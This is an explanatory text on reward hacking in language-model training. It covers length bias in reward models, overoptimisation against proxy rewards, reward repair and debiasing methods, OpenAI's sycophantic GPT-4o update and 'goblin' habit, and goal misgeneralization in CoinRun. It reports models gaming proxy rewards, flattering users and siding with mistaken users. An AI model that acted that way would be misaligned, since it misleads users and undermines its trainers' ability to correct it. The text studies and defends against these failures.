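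The first two rows show that a slight preference for length in the data can become a strong one in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training comparison. For most comparisons, its confidence stayed near zero. Its confident rankings mostly favoured the longer answer, as did the great majority of its confident but wrong rankings. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples, in which length predicts the winner, have a disproportionate effect on training.

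They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length and peaked at a target length. Simulated annotators, which are language models standing in for people, preferred these models to the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets. They preferred the models trained on learned rewards in 58%, 58% and 63% of comparisons, so the length reward worked about as well as the learned ones.

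Any preference the simulated annotators have for long answers explains at most part of the result. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons, although on WebGPT and RLCD these answers were longer than those of the models trained on length. Removing the KL penalty also reduced the win rates, to 53%, 58% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Length was a fairly good proxy in this experiment, as long as the designers set a target length and kept the model close to its starting point.

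They then tried to correct the reward models. One method *balances* the data by discarding comparisons until, for each difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. Yet the language model trained with it wrote shorter answers than before training and won 57% of comparisons against the one trained with the original reward.

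Another method adds new comparisons to the data, in which a rejected answer to the right question beats a preferred answer to a different question. The winner depends on relevance, and length barely helps predict it. The correlations with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The language models trained with these rewards won 49%, 58% and 44% of comparisons against the originals, so improving the reward model didn't reliably improve the language model.

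Subtracting a length penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning was less successful. On two of the three datasets, training did not increase the reward. Other developers separate length from quality within the reward model itself. ODIN, for example, has one output for each and uses only the quality output to train the language model.

### Gold and proxy rewards

Learned rewards show the same pattern of early gains and later losses as the theory of selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying people to judge huge numbers of answers, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy while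 also tracking the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

- **Best-of-n sampling:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which it returns to its starting value. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 answers per question, and the gain disappears at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

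If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed error, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. It declines instead, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the error has some other distribution or another kind of failure is involved.

Larger proxies and more comparisons produced higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, while training four times on the same data didn't. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiments don't yield an explicit law for how the amount of data affects the results. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence. It worked like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

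The gold model is itself a learned reward. If it favours long answers, a proxy that copies this preference counts as accurate. The curves therefore measure how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data, and don't include the gold model's own errors about what people prefer.

### Repairing a proxy after it fails

The proxies in this experiment learned from answers that the language model wrote before optimisation. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect comparisons after optimisation instead. Their method starts with a proxy that someone has written by hand and repeats three steps:

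1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with a reference policy's.
3. Use all the comparisons so far to learn a correction, and add it to the original proxy.

When the proxy ranks a pair of behaviours wrongly, the correction can either raise the reward of the better one or lower the reward of the worse one. The training loss favours lowering the reward of the worse one, because proxies that lead to reward hacking usually overrate bad behaviour. It also discourages changes where the proxy already matches human preferences. Both effects weaken in later rounds, in case the proxy's errors are of a different kind.

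In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, maximising length led to very long answers, with a length of 5 and an accuracy of −5. People would prefer the reference policy's answers to these in almost every comparison. A correction below −4 for the very long answers is enough to make the sound answers, with a length of 1, the optimum. A correction of −10 would make the repaired reward equal to accuracy for all three kinds. Nobody has to compare the short answers with the sound ones, because length already ranks them correctly.

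Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, their method needed substantially fewer comparisons to produce good policies than learning a reward from scratch did, and it outperformed other ways of modifying the proxy. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since it mainly provides a contrast. But the correction is also a learned reward, so it can learn correlated features of its own.

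### Biases in recent reward models

A correlation between reward and length isn't enough to show that a reward model is biased. In the running example, a reward equal to the network's estimate m would ignore length but still correlate with it at 0.42, because accurate answers tend to be longer. The best prediction, 0.39m + 0.37y, would correlate with length at 0.77. A test of bias should therefore vary length while holding accuracy fixed.

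Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with school mathematics problems. For each problem they generated an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose.

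All five of the reward models tested failed. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

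The reward for length has nevertheless become much weaker. Across the five models, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value. Singhal and colleagues found correlations between 0.55 and 0.72. The prompts and models differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

Other biases remain large. When Fein and colleagues began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge.

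The test for flattery used only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. The user then suggested one, and the table shows how often each model favoured it.

| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

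Even the best model sided with a mistaken user on about a quarter of the questions that it could otherwise answer.

The rewards also correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value. Formatting is another source of bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages as separate biases alongside length.

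Fein and colleagues' remedy works inside the reward model, where a list of numbers, h, represents each answer just before the network calculates the reward. They average h over verbose correct answers and over concise correct ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents verbosity. With p as a vector of length 1 in this direction, they replace h with

h − (p · h)p,

which removes everything that h contains along that direction. The reward model needs no retraining.

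This reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length on a general benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, the average correlation among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The smaller length bias brought little improvement in the answers that the models chose. When they picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, while accuracy on the general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

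The method reduced the penalty for hedging in every model but did not work for flattery. Reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. Fein and colleagues conclude that the models represent agreement in the same direction as useful information about the answer.

### Removing one feature can increase another

Correcting a reward for length can change other features of the answers, even if their weights in the reward stay the same. Suppose the reward is 0.5 times length plus 0.5 times confidence, both standardised and jointly normal. Their correlation under the reference policy is −0.5, because hedging makes answers longer. With a KL penalty of 1 per nat, the best policy raises each feature's mean by the feature's covariance with the reward, which is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for both.

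If the designer removes length from the reward, the reward's covariance with confidence becomes 0.5, so confidence rises twice as much as before. The length reward had been encouraging hedges, which held confidence down.

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They tested it by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the Skywork reward models. They subtracted a penalty proportional to length and compared three penalty levels, with four training runs at each level.

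| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty did not affect confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test and the model's tendency to give in to users stayed the same.

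Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. The experiment shows that both confidence and accuracy changed, but not that greater confidence made the answers less accurate. Shorter answers may have given the model less room to work out or qualify what it knew. Either way, a designer who checked only length would have considered the penalty a success.

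The side effect also depends on the model being trained. If the correlation between length and confidence were +0.5 in the calculation above, removing length from the reward would reduce the gain in confidence from 0.75 to 0.5. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't distinguish the two cases, because it contains no information about how the features correlate in the new model's answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed set of test answers can always show whether a correction has helped, shifted the problem to another feature or gone too far, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. In their proof, they keep the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and construct four reference policies that lead to different outcomes. They also prove that a designer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the true reward and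 the other unwanted features in the policies trained before and after the correction, but this covers only the features the designer thought to measure.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with all the necessary measurements. For twelve, researchers reported an improvement in the trained or selected answers without measuring a stated set of other features. With five, performance fell in at least one setting, although two of those results come from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. One of these five corrections is Fein and colleagues' method, which improved results for four of five reward models. The two papers share three authors, so their findings are not independent.

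A length penalty might also affect flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to online posts describing a conflict in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore favour siding with the writer, although it had no clear effect on flattery in the training experiment.

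### When length carries information

A correction can also remove information that the reward model needs. In the running example, the network had an imprecise estimate, m, of accuracy and improved it by using length. The table compares this reward with two corrected versions.

| Reward | Correlation with accuracy | Effect of padding on reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39m + 0.37y | 0.78 | Rises |
| m | 0.71 | None |
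| m − 0.6y | 0.50 | Falls |

Removing length from the reward means that padding no longer raises an answer's score, but it makes the ranking of ordinary answers slightly worse. This may be worthwhile if the language model would otherwise learn to pad its answers. The third reward is uncorrelated with length and does much worse. Accurate answers are longer on average, so a reward that favours accuracy can avoid correlating with length only by penalising it.

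Trying to remove all correlation between reward and length can therefore create the bias that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method by Huang and colleagues that fits a smooth curve of reward against length over all prompts, then subtracts it. The average correlation over all prompts, ignoring signs, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But on a set of general instructions, all four newer reward models now penalised length among answers to the same prompt, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, one reward model's choices became 3.6 percentage points less accurate. The correlation that the method removed came partly from differences between prompts, which a language model can't change.

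Confidence can be informative too. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence statements that reward models preferred and whether the answers were correct. Removing the direction associated with confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which was initially better calibrated. Removing only half of the component along that direction left the second model's correlation at about 0.35. How much to remove therefore depends on how much of the feature's weight is justified, and finding the right amount requires answers that someone has checked for correctness.

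### Thumbs up and goblins

Developers of deployed models combine several rewards, and changing their relative weights can make an incidental feature increase the total reward. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

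According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users' ratings are usually informative, since a thumbs-down tends to mean that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable responses.

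A small change in a reward's weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on users' ratings. If ratings have 30% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer's total is 0.1 lower. If ratings have 40%, its total is 0.2 higher, and an optimiser will favour it.

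OpenAI's automated evaluations and its trials with a small number of users looked good before the release. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. The trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could repeat the error in the reward instead of revealing it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

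OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version of the model. It also promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The new reward may not have been the only cause, because the update also included newer data and changes to memory. Neither account gives measurements of how much each change contributed, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

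A later case shows more clearly how training can reward a feature that nobody had in mind. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began habitually mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

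OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the two creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality, which was intended to encourage a playful style, gave higher average scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Goblins were thus a correlated feature that the designers didn't value in itself.

The habit spread beyond the personality that OpenAI had rewarded. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions as in responses with them. OpenAI suggests that some of the model's own outputs then became training examples, which made the habit stronger.

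OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 used the words less often after the personality was retired. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the words. Correcting the reward therefore doesn't necessarily correct a model that has already learned from it, or from outputs that the reward shaped.

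### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also learn to pursue a correlated feature when the reward is exactly right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward.

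Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which in training had always earned the same reward as going to the coin.

A designer could find the error in a reward model by having it score a padded answer. In CoinRun, the error is in what the policy learned, and inspecting the reward would not reveal it, because the reward is correct in every level, including the new ones. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so going to the end earned the same reward as going to the coin.

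Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. But a policy that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles.

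More varied training is an effective remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

How much variation is needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large, because the cheese was never far from the corner and heading there still worked fairly well.

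Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy for designers who can't obtain rewards in the new environment. Their algorithm, ACE, uses unlabelled images from the new levels to produce two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person sees an example of each and picks the correct one, which the agent then trains on. This agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that maximised the average of the two rewards without human input. The person's choice added about 6 percentage points, roughly half of the total improvement over the standard agent. ACE is proprietary, and these are its developers' own results.
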